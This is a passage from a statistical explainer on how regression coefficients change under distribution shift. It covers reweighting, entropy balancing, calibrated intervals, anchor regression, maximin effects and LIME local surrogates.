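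The method also works for ordinary regression coefficients. In a regression of wine quality on 11 chemical properties, fitted mostly to red wines, the directional values for the pH coefficient ranged from 0.55 for a shift in free sulphur dioxide to 0.97 for a shift in either sulphates or pH.

### What other distances allow

A shift measured by KL divergence can only make existing cases more or less common. Other distances allow different changes, and set 4 of Anscombe's quartet shows how much the choice of distance matters.

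| Distance | What can change | Bringing the slope in set 4 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Source cases become more or less common | Impossible |
| Chi-square | The same, but very large weights cost more | Impossible |
| Total variation | A share of the cases moves anywhere | Any share is enough, however small |
| Wasserstein | Any case can move, and longer moves cost more | An average move of 0.5 per case is enough |

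The chi-square divergence is the average over P of (q/p − 1)². Bringing an average of μ to zero requires a chi-square divergence of at least μ²/σ², whatever the shape of the distribution. For small shifts, the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the two will usually rank fragile coefficients in the same order.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest total variation or Wasserstein distance when the target may contain values that the source lacks. Total variation is too permissive for a slope because it limits the share of cases that move but not how far they move. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) shows that if even a tiny share of cases can move anywhere, the worst case for an unbounded loss is infinite. Similarly, one sufficiently extreme case can give a regression line any slope.

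Wasserstein distance charges for how far each case moves. In set 4, lowering the outcome at x = 19 from 12.5 to 7.0 flattens the line, and spread over 11 cases that is a move of 0.5 each. This matches the common-sense view that the slope is fragile. *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) uses a standard guarantee for this distance: if a function changes by at most L per unit of movement, its average changes by at most L times the distance. A slope depends on products of inputs and outcomes, so the guarantee needs bounded data. The analyst must also decide how many dollars of income count as much as one year of age, and the answer can change which coefficient looks most fragile. (A later section covers regression methods that protect against Wasserstein shifts.)

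Conditional shift can also be measured in units of the outcome. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which studies language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, assumes that the average outcome at each input value differs between source and target by at most Γ, and examines how large Γ must be to reverse a conclusion. For a regression with one input whose distribution stays fixed, the slope can change by at most Γ·E|x − x̄|/Var(x), where x̄ is the mean of x. If x is normally distributed and R² = 0.1, Γ must be at least 0.40 standard deviations of the outcome for the slope to reach zero. A subject expert could debate directly whether a shift that large is plausible.

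To choose a plausible maximum for Γ, the paper relies on evidence that conditional shift is typically no larger than covariate shift, which an analyst can measure. This is a reasonable starting point, but it would fail in the credit-card example, where the slope changed sign without any covariate shift.

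## Correcting coefficients for a known target population

Analysts often know who is in the target population before they see any of its outcomes. For example, a lender may have next year's applications but not yet know who will repay. If the only change is covariate shift, the analyst can estimate β(Q) by combining the target's inputs with the source's outcomes.

### Weighting the source cases

Under covariate shift, a case's importance weight depends only on its inputs: w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are now the densities of the inputs alone. Any average over the target then equals a weighted average over the source:

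E_Q[g(X, Y)] = E_P[w(X)·g(X, Y)].

The target coefficients depend on only two averages, E_Q[XXᵀ] and E_Q[XY]. Estimating both from weighted source cases gives

β̂_w = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy,

where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. As the source sample grows, β̂_w approaches β(Q). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits this method to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

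In the earlier credit example, the score is u² and the target covers only the upper half of the source's range. The weight is therefore 0 below u = 0.5 and 2 above it, and the weighted line has the correct target slope of 1.5.

As with any reweighting, the source must contain every kind of case that the target contains. Analysts rarely know p and q, but they can estimate the weights by pooling the inputs from both populations and training a classifier to predict which cases came from the target. Each case's weight is the predicted odds that it came from the target, multiplied by the source sample size and divided by the target sample size.

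If the true relationship is linear, the source line is already correct for the target, so weighting only makes the estimate noisier. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the line is correct and the noise has constant variance, the unweighted fit has a lower expected error on the target than any of the weighted fits they consider. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that when the model is correct, maximum likelihood on unweighted source data is minimax optimal, meaning roughly that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee.

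### What weighting costs

A few source cases with very large weights can dominate the fit. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ²,

which is the number of equally weighted cases that would estimate an average about as precisely. The weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample n_eff is about n/E_P[w²].

Suppose an input is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in the source and δ in the target. Then w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and

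E_P[w²] = e^(−δ²)·E_P[e^(2δx)] = e^(−δ²)·e^(2δ²) = e^(δ²).

The effective sample size is e^(−δ²) times the original. A slope estimate loses more precision than this implies, because the cases with the largest weights also have extreme inputs. If the linear model is correct and the noise has constant variance, weighting multiplies the slope's variance by (1 + δ²)e^(δ²).

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Effective share for an average | Effective share for a slope |
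|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 62% |
| 1 | 37% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

With a shift of two standard deviations, 10,000 source cases are equivalent to about 183 for estimating an average and 37 for a slope. Shifts in several inputs add up, so if ten independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, the effective share of cases for estimating an average is e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply as the number of features grows.

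Ignoring slight curvature can therefore be better than correcting for it. Suppose y = x + 0.1x² plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the mean of x moves from 0 to 1. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 in the source and 1.2 in the target. Large-sample formulas for the weighted and unweighted slopes imply that weighting reduces the expected squared error only if the source has more than about 150 cases.

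### Partial weights

A compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. In the normal example, this makes the source resemble a population with mean λδ. With δ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the effective share for an average rises from 1.8 percent to 37 percent, but the coefficients now describe a population halfway between the source and the target. They may be good enough for prediction alone, but they are not estimates of β(Q), which matters to anyone trying to explain the target.

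Zhang and colleagues fit lines with λ = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, instead of choosing a single λ. They then average the lines' coefficients in the proportions that minimise the estimated error on the target. They tested this on US birth records, predicting birth weights in 2024 from samples of 50 to 200 births in 2016. Full weighting predicted worse than no weighting at every sample size.

With 200 births, the squared error of full weighting was on average 0.00099 kg² higher than that of the best method in each trial. The gap was 0.00088 for the unweighted line and 0.00051 for the averaged line. Capping the largest tenth of the weights only reduced the gap for full weighting to 0.00097. These differences are small, but they show that a theoretically correct adjustment can make predictions worse. In simulations, the unweighted line did well when the sample was small and noisy, and stronger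 weighting became more competitive as the noise fell.

### Matching published averages

Sometimes the analyst has only a few published figures about the target, such as its average age and income. Entropy balancing chooses weights that match these averages while staying as close to equal as possible. If zᵢ lists the features of case i whose target averages are available, the method minimises Σwᵢ ln(n·wᵢ), subject to

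Σwᵢ = 1 and Σwᵢzᵢ = the target averages.

The solution has the form wᵢ ∝ exp(λᵀzᵢ), where λ now has one entry per feature. This is the exponential tilting from the previous section, but toward the target's averages instead of toward a coefficient of zero.

Matching the mean gives exactly the importance weights in the normal example, but not in the credit example, where the true target slope is 1.5. Matching the target's average credit use of 0.75 gives a slope of 1.24, and also matching the average of u² gives 1.43. The weighted sample then has the right averages but still includes some applicants with u below 0.5, and the target has none. For a regression, it therefore helps to match the averages of the inputs' squares and products as well as their means.

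If the publisher of the target data also reports the average product of every pair of inputs, and of every input with the outcome, the analyst can calculate β(Q) directly, without the source data.

### Adjustment across 65 study sites

Weighting on inputs works only if there is no conditional shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested this with two projects, Pipeline and Many Labs 1, in which many sites repeated the same social science experiments. Together, the projects provided 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis and pair of sites, the test had three steps:

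1. Take all the data from one site (the source), but only the participants' characteristics from the other (the target). These included age, gender, education, income and political ideology.
2. Calculate a 95 percent prediction interval for the effect that the target site will find.
3. Check whether the interval contains the effect that the target site actually found.

The interval has to allow for sampling error at both sites, because nobody knows the true effect at the target site.

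Intervals that ignored shift contained the target's result less than 95 percent of the time. So did intervals that adjusted for participants' characteristics, whether by entropy balancing or by a doubly robust method, which combines weights with a model of the outcome. The adjusted intervals sometimes contained the target's result less often than the unadjusted ones, because they underestimated the uncertainty that remained after adjustment. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the source estimate closer to the target's result.

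The sites were trying to run identical experiments, and the Pipeline project invited laboratories with participants in whom the original finding should, in theory, replicate. If measured characteristics cannot explain the differences among these sites, they seem even less likely to explain the differences that arise when a company applies an old regression to a new market.

Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from Lu and colleagues' analysis of welfare-to-work experiments, in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the differences between sites. They also cite a more favourable study by Kern and colleagues, who found that adjusted estimates were unbiased on average across sites. However, these estimates could still have large errors at individual sites if those errors cancel out.

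### Predicting the unmeasured shift

Jin and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern when they put the two kinds of shift on comparable scales. Let φ be a score for each participant whose average is the treatment effect, and let φ_P(X) be its average in the source among people with characteristics X. Then

E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] = {E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]} + E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)].

The part in braces comes from covariate shift, and the last term from conditional shift. (For a regression coefficient, the influence score multiplied by the sample size can play the role of φ, to first order.)

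To measure conditional shift, they divide the last term by the source standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X). To measure covariate shift, they calculate the root mean square of the differences in each characteristic's mean, in source standard deviations. Measured this way, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites. It also tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger, so an analyst can use the covariate shift to judge how much the unmeasured relationship might have changed.

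This is compatible with the welfare-to-work result. Suppose φ has a standard deviation of 1, and participants' characteristics explain 1 percent of its variance. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 0.995. If both parts shift in the same direction by a tenth of their own standard deviations, covariate shift contributes 0.01 to the difference between sites and conditional shift contributes about 0.1. Adjusting for characteristics would remove only 9 percent of the difference, even though the two standardised shifts are equal.

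To use this pattern, Jin and colleagues take the covariate-adjusted estimate and add and subtract t·s, where t is the covariate shift measure and s is the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X). These intervals reached 95 percent coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift also had good coverage but were much wider. When the same sites had already tested other hypotheses, the researchers could estimate the usual ratio of conditional to covariate shift from those results, and the intervals were still much narrower than the worst-case ones.

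### The random-shift model

A model of many small, accidental changes could produce this pattern. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, construct it in three steps:

1. Divide all possible cases into m groups that are equally likely.
2. Multiply each group's probability by an independent random weight W, which is always positive.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

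The groups depend on every variable, measured or not, so both the inputs and their relationship to the outcome can change. When m is large, the average of any variable moves by a roughly normal amount with mean zero and variance κ² times the variable's own variance, where

κ² = Var(W)/(m·E[W]²).

Since κ is the same for every variable, an analyst can estimate it from the inputs and apply it to a coefficient.

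Random shifts are much less harmful than worst-case ones. Suppose there are 400 groups and the standard deviation of W is half its mean. A typical average then moves by κ = 0.025 standard deviations. The chi-square divergence between the two populations is about 0.25, and a worst-case shift of that size could move an average by 0.5 standard deviations, 20 times as far, because the 400 changes would all move the average in the same direction instead of mostly canceling out.

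### Intervals that include random shift

An ordinary 95 percent interval for a coefficient is β̂ ± 1.96σ/√n, where σ/√n is the sandwich standard error. A calibrated interval adds the uncertainty from the shift:

β̂ ± 1.96σ·√(1/n + κ²).

Suppose the source and target each have 10,000 cases, and the root-mean-square difference in their input means is 0.05 standard deviations. The squared difference is 0.0025. Sampling error accounts for 0.0002 of that (2/10,000), leaving κ² = 0.0023. The interval is then 4.9 times as wide as the ordinary one. Even an unlimited source sample would be no more informative about the target than a random sample of about 435 (1/κ²) target cases.

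When there are no target data, Jeong and Rothenhäusler estimate the strength of the shift by comparing several reasonable analyses of the same source data. The method assumes that without a shift, the analyses would differ only by sampling error. Regressions with different control variables often estimate different quantities, so this assumption can easily fail.

Adding and subtracting t·s also needs care outside experiments. In an experiment, researchers assign treatments at random in the same way at every site, so part of the variation in φ cannot shift, which makes the conditional shift smaller. An ordinary regression lacks this protection, and with many inputs the random-shift model implies that the standardised conditional shift would exceed t about 32 percent of the time. Using 1.96·t·s therefore seems safer.

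### Updating a line from target summaries

Published summaries sometimes include outcomes. A retailer might have detailed sales records for its own shop but only average sales per item for its franchises. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, present a method for this situation called SAGE. For a least-squares line, it works as follows:

1. Fit the line to the source, and multiply each case's inputs by its residual r. These products average zero in the source.
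2. Regress the products on the features whose target averages are available, such as membership of a group and the inputs and outcome within that group.
3. Multiply the resulting coefficients by the differences between the target's and the source's averages. This estimates E_Q[X·r].
4. Add γ·E_P[XXᵀ]⁻¹E_Q[X·r] to the source coefficients, using the estimate from step 3.

With γ = 1, this is the shift identity with the source's matrix in place of the target's. A smaller γ guards against noise in the summaries. Under the random-shift model, the best choice is

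γ = (1/n_s + κ²)/(1/n_s + κ² + 1/n_t),

where n_s is the number of source cases and n_t is the number of target cases behind the summaries. With 5,000 source cases and 300 target cases, γ is 0.06 if there is no shift and 0.75 if κ = 0.1. An analyst who ignored a shift of that size would barely move the line.

Because the summaries include outcomes, SAGE can correct for some conditional shift if the summaries are detailed enough. In the earlier credit-card example, the slope changed sign while the average number of cards and the average missed-payment score stayed the same. The change would show up only in more detailed summaries, such as separate averages for people with few cards and people with many.

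Zhang and Rothenhäusler tried the method on blood-lead data from survey years at least ten years apart, with 1,000 source cases. The average squared prediction errors were:

| Method | Summaries of 800 people | Summaries of 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Source line | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| SAGE with γ = 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE with estimated γ | 0.074 | 0.085 |

Even summaries of ten people helped on average. In data on daily sales at ten shops, SAGE improved on the source line for all nine target shops, but entropy balancing matched or beat it for three of them. A version for neural networks, trained on Californian hospital payments, reduced the error by about 26 to 39 percent in three Midwestern states but made little difference in two others, Indiana and Missouri.

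These results concern predictions and don't test the coefficients. SAGE also provides confidence intervals for β(Q), but their theoretical guarantee requires many summary features, because a few features give only a rough estimate of κ.

### When the change is deliberate

The random-shift model describes deliberate changes poorly. Jin and colleagues give the example of one site that recruits university students and another that recruits only middle-aged people. Researchers might also choose participants so that the measured characteristics match exactly across sites. The covariate shift would then be zero, but the unmeasured shift could be any size, so an interval based on the covariate shift would be far too narrow. If sites change the experiment's materials or procedures, the variables may not even mean the same thing at each site.

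Deliberately choosing varied groups can also make the intervals too wide. Jin and colleagues repeated their analysis on 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to be different from one another. Covariate shift still exceeded conditional shift for most pairs of groups, but often by so much that the intervals were wider than necessary. This is probably because those researchers chose groups that differed in measured characteristics, which increased the covariate shift more than the conditional shift.

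An analyst can partly check the random-shift model by transforming the variables so that they are uncorrelated in the source, dividing each source-target difference by its sampling error, and plotting the results against normal quantiles. Random shift should give a straight line that is steeper than sampling error alone would give. Zhang and Rothenhäusler found roughly this pattern in the shop data. The blood-lead data gave an S-shaped curve for some pairs of widely separated years, such as 1999 and 2017, which suggests that random changes were not the only cause. SAGE still improved predictions there, although its guarantees assume random shift.

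Analysts can use the plot to check only the variables for which they have target data. In consumer lending, the difference between accepted and rejected applicants comes from the lender's decisions, which may depend on information missing from the credit file. The random-shift model does little to justify using an interval calibrated on accepted applicants for rejected ones. Obtaining outcomes for even a small random sample of the target population would be more reliable.

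## Regression methods built for unknown shifts

Sometimes an analyst has to settle on a line without any data from the population it will describe. There is then nothing to reweight toward, but the analyst can still look for a line that predicts tolerably well in every population in some set F. Distributionally robust regression minimises the worst loss in that set:

min over β of [max over Q in F of E_Q[(Y − Xᵀβ)²]].

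"Robust" has two nearly opposite meanings here. As Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann explain, outlier-resistant methods such as Huber regression treat badly fitting cases as contamination and give them less weight, while distributionally robust methods give them more weight because they may be more common in the target distribution.

The choice of F determines what the line is protected against.

### Small movements of the inputs

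Suppose every case keeps its outcome but its inputs can move, and the average squared distance moved is at most δ. The resulting set of distributions is a Wasserstein ball around the sample. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove that the worst loss in this ball has a simple form:

max over Q of E_Q[(Y − Xᵀβ)²] = (√MSE(β) + √δ·‖β‖)²,

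where MSE(β) is the ordinary mean squared error on the sample and ‖β‖ is the length of the coefficient vector, leaving out the intercept because the constant cannot move. Protecting against every distribution in the ball is therefore the same as ordinary fitting with a penalty on large coefficients.

Moving a case's inputs by a distance d changes its residual by at most d·‖β‖. The most harmful shift moves each case in proportion to its existing residual. This multiplies all the residuals by the same factor and adds √δ·‖β‖ to their root mean square.

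In a regression with one input of variance 1, a slope of 0.5 and noise of variance 1, setting δ = 0.04 moves a typical case by 0.2 standard deviations. In the worst case, this raises the ordinary line's squared error from 1 to 1.21. The robust slope is 0.30 instead of 0.5, and it falls to exactly zero once δ reaches the regression's R², which is 0.2 here. Random movements do far less harm. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows that independent measurement error in an input adds only its variance times the squared coefficient to the squared error, which in this example rises from 1 to 1.01.

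The penalty also depends on how the analyst measures distance. With straight-line distance, ‖β‖ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. If the distance is instead the largest change in any single input, ‖β‖ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The method is then the square-root lasso, which sets some coefficients exactly to zero. A zero may therefore result from the choice of distance, even if the input is relevant.

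To choose the radius, Blanchet and his co-authors collect the least-squares coefficients of every distribution in the ball, and use the smallest δ for which this collection contains the true coefficients with, say, 95 percent confidence. For the square-root lasso with d inputs and n cases, this leads to

√δ = (π/(π−2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ gives quantiles of the standard normal distribution and α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. With ten standardised inputs, √δ is 0.24 for 1,000 cases and 0.024 for 100,000. On simulated and real data, Blanchet and colleagues found that this rule performed about as well as cross-validation, which tries many penalties on held-out data, and it needs only one fit.

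This radius shrinks as the sample grows, so it protects only against sampling error. An analyst worried about a real shift needs a radius based on something else, such as the distances between past populations.

The ball also doesn't represent covariate shift very well. In the credit example where the risk score is u², an applicant with a higher u has a higher score, but the ball lets u change while the score stays fixed. Any positive radius makes the slope smaller than the source's slope of 1, whereas the target's slope was 1.5.

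### Larger versions of shifts already seen

Source data often come from several hospitals, days or laboratory batches, and the differences between them are a clue to future differences. Anchor regression uses a variable A, called the anchor, that records where each case came from. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the residual and r̄_A the average residual among cases with the same value of A. The method minimises

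E[(r − r̄_A)²] + γ·E[r̄_A²].

The first term is the error within groups, and the second is γ times the error in the groups' averages. With γ = 1, the two add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between groups. A larger γ puts more weight on fitting every group's average, and in the limit the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

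Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove which shifts this covers, assuming that the variables form a linear system and that the anchor moves them by an amount MA, where M is a fixed matrix. The expression above is then exactly the worst squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ,

meaning that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, the shifts go in directions in which the anchor already moves the variables, and can be up to √γ times as large as those in the source. They can affect the outcome and even unmeasured variables, provided the anchor affects those too. The formulas linking the variables to each other have to stay the same, as does the distribution of the noise.

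Their main example has two equally large groups, with A = 1 and A = −1. An unmeasured variable H affects both the input and the outcome:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H and the noise terms have variance 1. Working through the formula gives a slope of (4+γ)/(2+γ). The table shows the squared error when a new population has the constant t in place of A.

| γ | Slope | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
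|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| No limit | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The slope of 1 in the last row is the causal effect of X on Y. This slope has the same prediction error however far X shifts, but it predicts worse than the other slopes when the shift is small. In a variant where the anchor shifts H instead of X, it predicts worse than the slopes for γ = 0, 1 or 5 at every size of shift.

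### Choosing γ for bicycles and hospitals

If all the variables are normal, setting γ to 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, minimises the 95th percentile of the error across values of the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues don't recommend relying on this with real data. They suggest using cross-validation that keeps each group entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part, and picking the γ that minimises a chosen percentile of the group errors.

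One test of anchor regression used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with the weather as inputs and the day as the anchor. For the 90th percentile of daily error, the best γ was about 2, which gave an error 10 percent lower than least squares. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35. An analyst therefore has to decide whether high-error days matter more than low-error days before choosing γ.

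Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead in a database not used in training. With the source database as the anchor, linear anchor regression reduced the squared error by around 1 to 3 percent for three of the target databases: a hospital in Salzburg, patients with suspected infections in Zigong, and a children's hospital in Zhejiang.

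These gains look small, so the researchers also asked how many local patients a model trained only on target data would need to predict equally well. That number roughly doubled with anchor regression for Salzburg, Zigong and a large American database. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched anchor regression.

The gains also depend on picking a good γ, which is hard without target outcomes. Choosing γ by leaving out one database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for ordinary adult units but too small for the most dissimilar ones. The best γ fell by a factor of about ten whenever they made the usual penalty on coefficient size ten times stronger, so an analyst can't set γ just from a guess about the size of future shifts. The method still helped when they used diagnosis codes as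 anchors, even though hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, which violates the assumption that the other variables don't affect the anchor.

### The worst of several groups

Anchor regression uses one set of coefficients and protects against shifts in averages. If the coefficients themselves differ between groups, an analyst may want a line that is useful in all of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, propose maximising the variance explained in the worst group:

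max over β of [min over groups g of (E_g[Y²] − E_g[(Y − Xᵀβ)²])].

The outcome has mean zero, so the quantity in the inner brackets is the improvement over always predicting the average. If group g has coefficients b_g and the inputs have covariance matrix Σ in every group, this improvement equals 2βᵀΣb_g − βᵀΣβ.

This is 2βb_g − β² when there is one input with variance 1. If the group slopes are 2 and 0.5, the group with slope 0.5 gains less for any positive β. Its gain, β − β², is largest at β = 0.5, so the maximin slope is 0.5. If the slopes are 1 and −0.5, any nonzero β predicts worse than the average in the group whose slope has the opposite sign, so the maximin slope is 0.

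Minimising the worst group's squared error gives different answers. In the table, the group with the higher slope has 90 percent of the cases, and the noise is equally large in both groups.

| Group slopes | Least squares on all cases | Smallest worst-group error | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 |

A slope of 1.25 balances the errors of the groups with slopes 2 and 0.5, but in the group with slope 0.5 it predicts worse than the average outcome does. The slope that minimizes worst-group error is also sensitive to noise. It moves from 1.25 to 0.5 if the noise variance is 1 in the group with slope 2 and 4 in the group with slope 0.5, and to 2 if the variances are swapped. The slope then depends more on which group is hard to predict than on what the groups have in common.

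Worst-group error can also be hard to minimise. In simulations for *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026), the inputs varied about 100,000 times as much in some directions as in others. Standard gradient-based methods quickly reduced the average error but made slow progress in the directions that determined the worst group's error.

With several inputs, the maximin coefficients are the weighted average of the groups' coefficient vectors that is closest to zero, where the squared distance of β from zero is βᵀΣβ. *Magging* (2014) presents a simple way to estimate them by fitting a regression to each group and combining the fits. If zero is a weighted average of the groups' coefficient vectors, all the maximin coefficients are zero, even though the inputs may still have effects in some or all groups. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat zero coefficients as a warning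 that an ordinary regression on the pooled data would probably mislead.

Adding another group either leaves the coefficients unchanged or moves them closer to zero. This protects against being misled by one unusual group, but a single group with reversed coefficients can also reduce the estimate to zero for a relationship that holds in every other group.

### Maximin effects in practice

Meinshausen and Bühlmann forecast changes in the euro–dollar exchange rate with a 60-coefficient regression fitted to more than half a million minute-by-minute observations. The least-squares fit worked well early in the training period but less well as the period went on, and it did much worse on later data. A maximin fit to three consecutive blocks of the same observations performed about as well on the later data as in training.

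They also predicted the volatility of companies' shares from the words in their annual reports. They trained on 3,000 reports, tested on just over 16,000 and used up to 4.27 million word counts as inputs. With lasso penalties, the maximin fit explained about as much variance on average as the pooled fit, and its performance varied less between random batches of 500 reports. With a ridge penalty and three groups, it was also about a thousand times faster.

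The reports had no natural groups, so the researchers had to choose how many blocks to use. They split the training data in half 100 times, fitted the maximin coefficients to blocks from one half, and chose the number of blocks that gave the highest explained variance in the worst block of the other half. The same approach can set the size of the penalty.

Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, extends the maximin method to a target whose inputs are distributed differently from those of any source group. The target's distribution of the outcome given the inputs can be any mixture of the source groups' distributions, and Σ now comes from the target. If an input's coefficient has the same sign in every group, its maximin coefficient has that sign too. If the sign varies across groups, the maximin coefficient is generally not significant.

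A maximin coefficient isn't always zero when the groups' coefficients have opposite signs. Suppose two groups have coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −1), and both inputs have variance 1 in the target. The maximin coefficients are (1, 0) if the inputs are uncorrelated, (1, −0.5) if their correlation is 0.5, and (1, 0.5) if it is −0.5. The second coefficient changes sign with the correlation between the target's inputs, even if the group coefficients stay the same. Anyone reporting it as a shared effect should also check the separate group coefficients.

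Confidence intervals are also difficult to construct, because the weights on the groups can jump when the data change slightly, so the estimates may not be close to normally distributed. In Guo's simulations, intervals that assumed normality contained the true value too rarely, and bootstrap intervals also failed. Guo instead samples many plausible sets of weights near the estimated one and uses them to build the interval. In data on yeast grown in several media, the method gave evidence of a stable effect of the gene KRE33 on colony growth. Some other genetic variants had significant effects in a single medium but no significant maximin effect.

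### Robust loss and accurate coefficients

These methods choose coefficients that keep prediction loss acceptable over many possible targets, or that summarise what several groups share. None of them estimates β(Q), and the resulting coefficients may not describe any particular population.

In the anchor example, suppose the target is the population with t = 1.8. An analyst who had outcomes from it would fit a line with slope 2 and intercept −1.8, and the squared error would be 3. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a slope of 1.29, an intercept of 0 and an error of 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the source's least-squares line. The anchor line therefore predicts better in the target but gives a worse explanation, because its slope is further from the target's than the source's 1.67 is. The slope of 1.29 is a compromise that limits the prediction error when nobody knows which way the target's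 averages will move. It matches neither the slope within each source group, which is 2, nor the causal effect, which is 1.

A robust fit can also hide how fragile a coefficient is. In the earlier normal example with R² = 0.1, a KL divergence of 0.053 was enough to bring the slope to zero. In this normal case, the worst shift of that size multiplies any line's squared error by the same factor, about 1.53. The line with the smallest worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary least-squares line, with its slope unchanged, even though one of the populations the robust fit protects against has a slope of zero.

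Blanchet and colleagues show that their robust coefficients are the least-squares coefficients of some distribution in the Wasserstein ball, but there is no reason to expect that distribution to be Q.

The conflict remains even when the target's inputs are known. Eyre and colleagues studied how noise in a fitted line grows under covariate shift, and they propose a correction that removes some of the coefficient vector's components. For each main direction in which the target's inputs vary, they compare the error from noise in the fit with the error from ignoring that direction, and drop the component if the error from noise would be larger. If the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1 and the correction drops their difference, both become 0.5. The predictions may well improve, but the equal coefficients aren't evidence that the two inputs matter equally.

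Gupta and Rothenhäusler point out that outlier-resistant estimators can still be unstable when the population changes, because the parameter itself is expected to change. In the u² credit example, no residual from the source line exceeds 1/6. Huber regression with any threshold above that gives the least-squares line, so its slope also goes from 1 to 1.5. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore prefer to tell practitioners which shifts would change a parameter, and to help them update it, instead of making the estimator robust.

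Anchor regression can still help with this if the analyst looks at the whole range of γ instead of one value. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if γ = 0 and the limit of very large γ give the same coefficients, every γ in between does too. If their linear model and a further, testable condition hold, least squares would then give the same coefficients after a shift of any size in the directions the anchor covers. In their two-group example the slopes are 2 and 1, so the comparison correctly shows that the coefficient depends on the population.

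They tried a weaker version of this check on gene activity in 13 human tissues. For each of 200 randomly chosen genes, they ranked the other genes by the smallest absolute value their coefficient took as γ went from 0 to 1. More of the top associations reappeared in other tissues than when they ranked genes with an ordinary lasso. The lasso's predictions averaged an R² of 0.37 on new samples from the same tissue, but slightly below zero on other tissues.

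## Linear explanations fitted around one prediction

A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to an AI model's outputs near one input, such as a single applicant's file. This can work because even a very curved model may be almost straight over a small region. Halving the interval on the parabola, for example, cut the line's largest error to a quarter.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In one example, a classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier would probably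 do badly on messages from other sources.

### How LIME works

LIME handles tables, text and images differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numerical tables:

1. Divide each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set.
2. Invent 5,000 cases. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
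3. Query the model on every invented case.
4. Recode each feature as 1 if its value falls in the same bin as the explained case, and 0 otherwise.
5. Weight each invented case by exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features in a different bin and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a weighted line to the model's outputs, with a small penalty on the squared coefficients, and report the largest coefficients.

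These coefficients compare bins rather than measure slopes. With equal weights, a coefficient would be the model's average output when the feature is in the explained case's bin, minus its average output when the feature is in the other three. In the credit example where the score is u² and u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an applicant with u = 0.4 gets a coefficient of −0.25. The score rises with u everywhere, so an applicant who read −0.25 as a slope and used more credit to lower the score would raise it instead.

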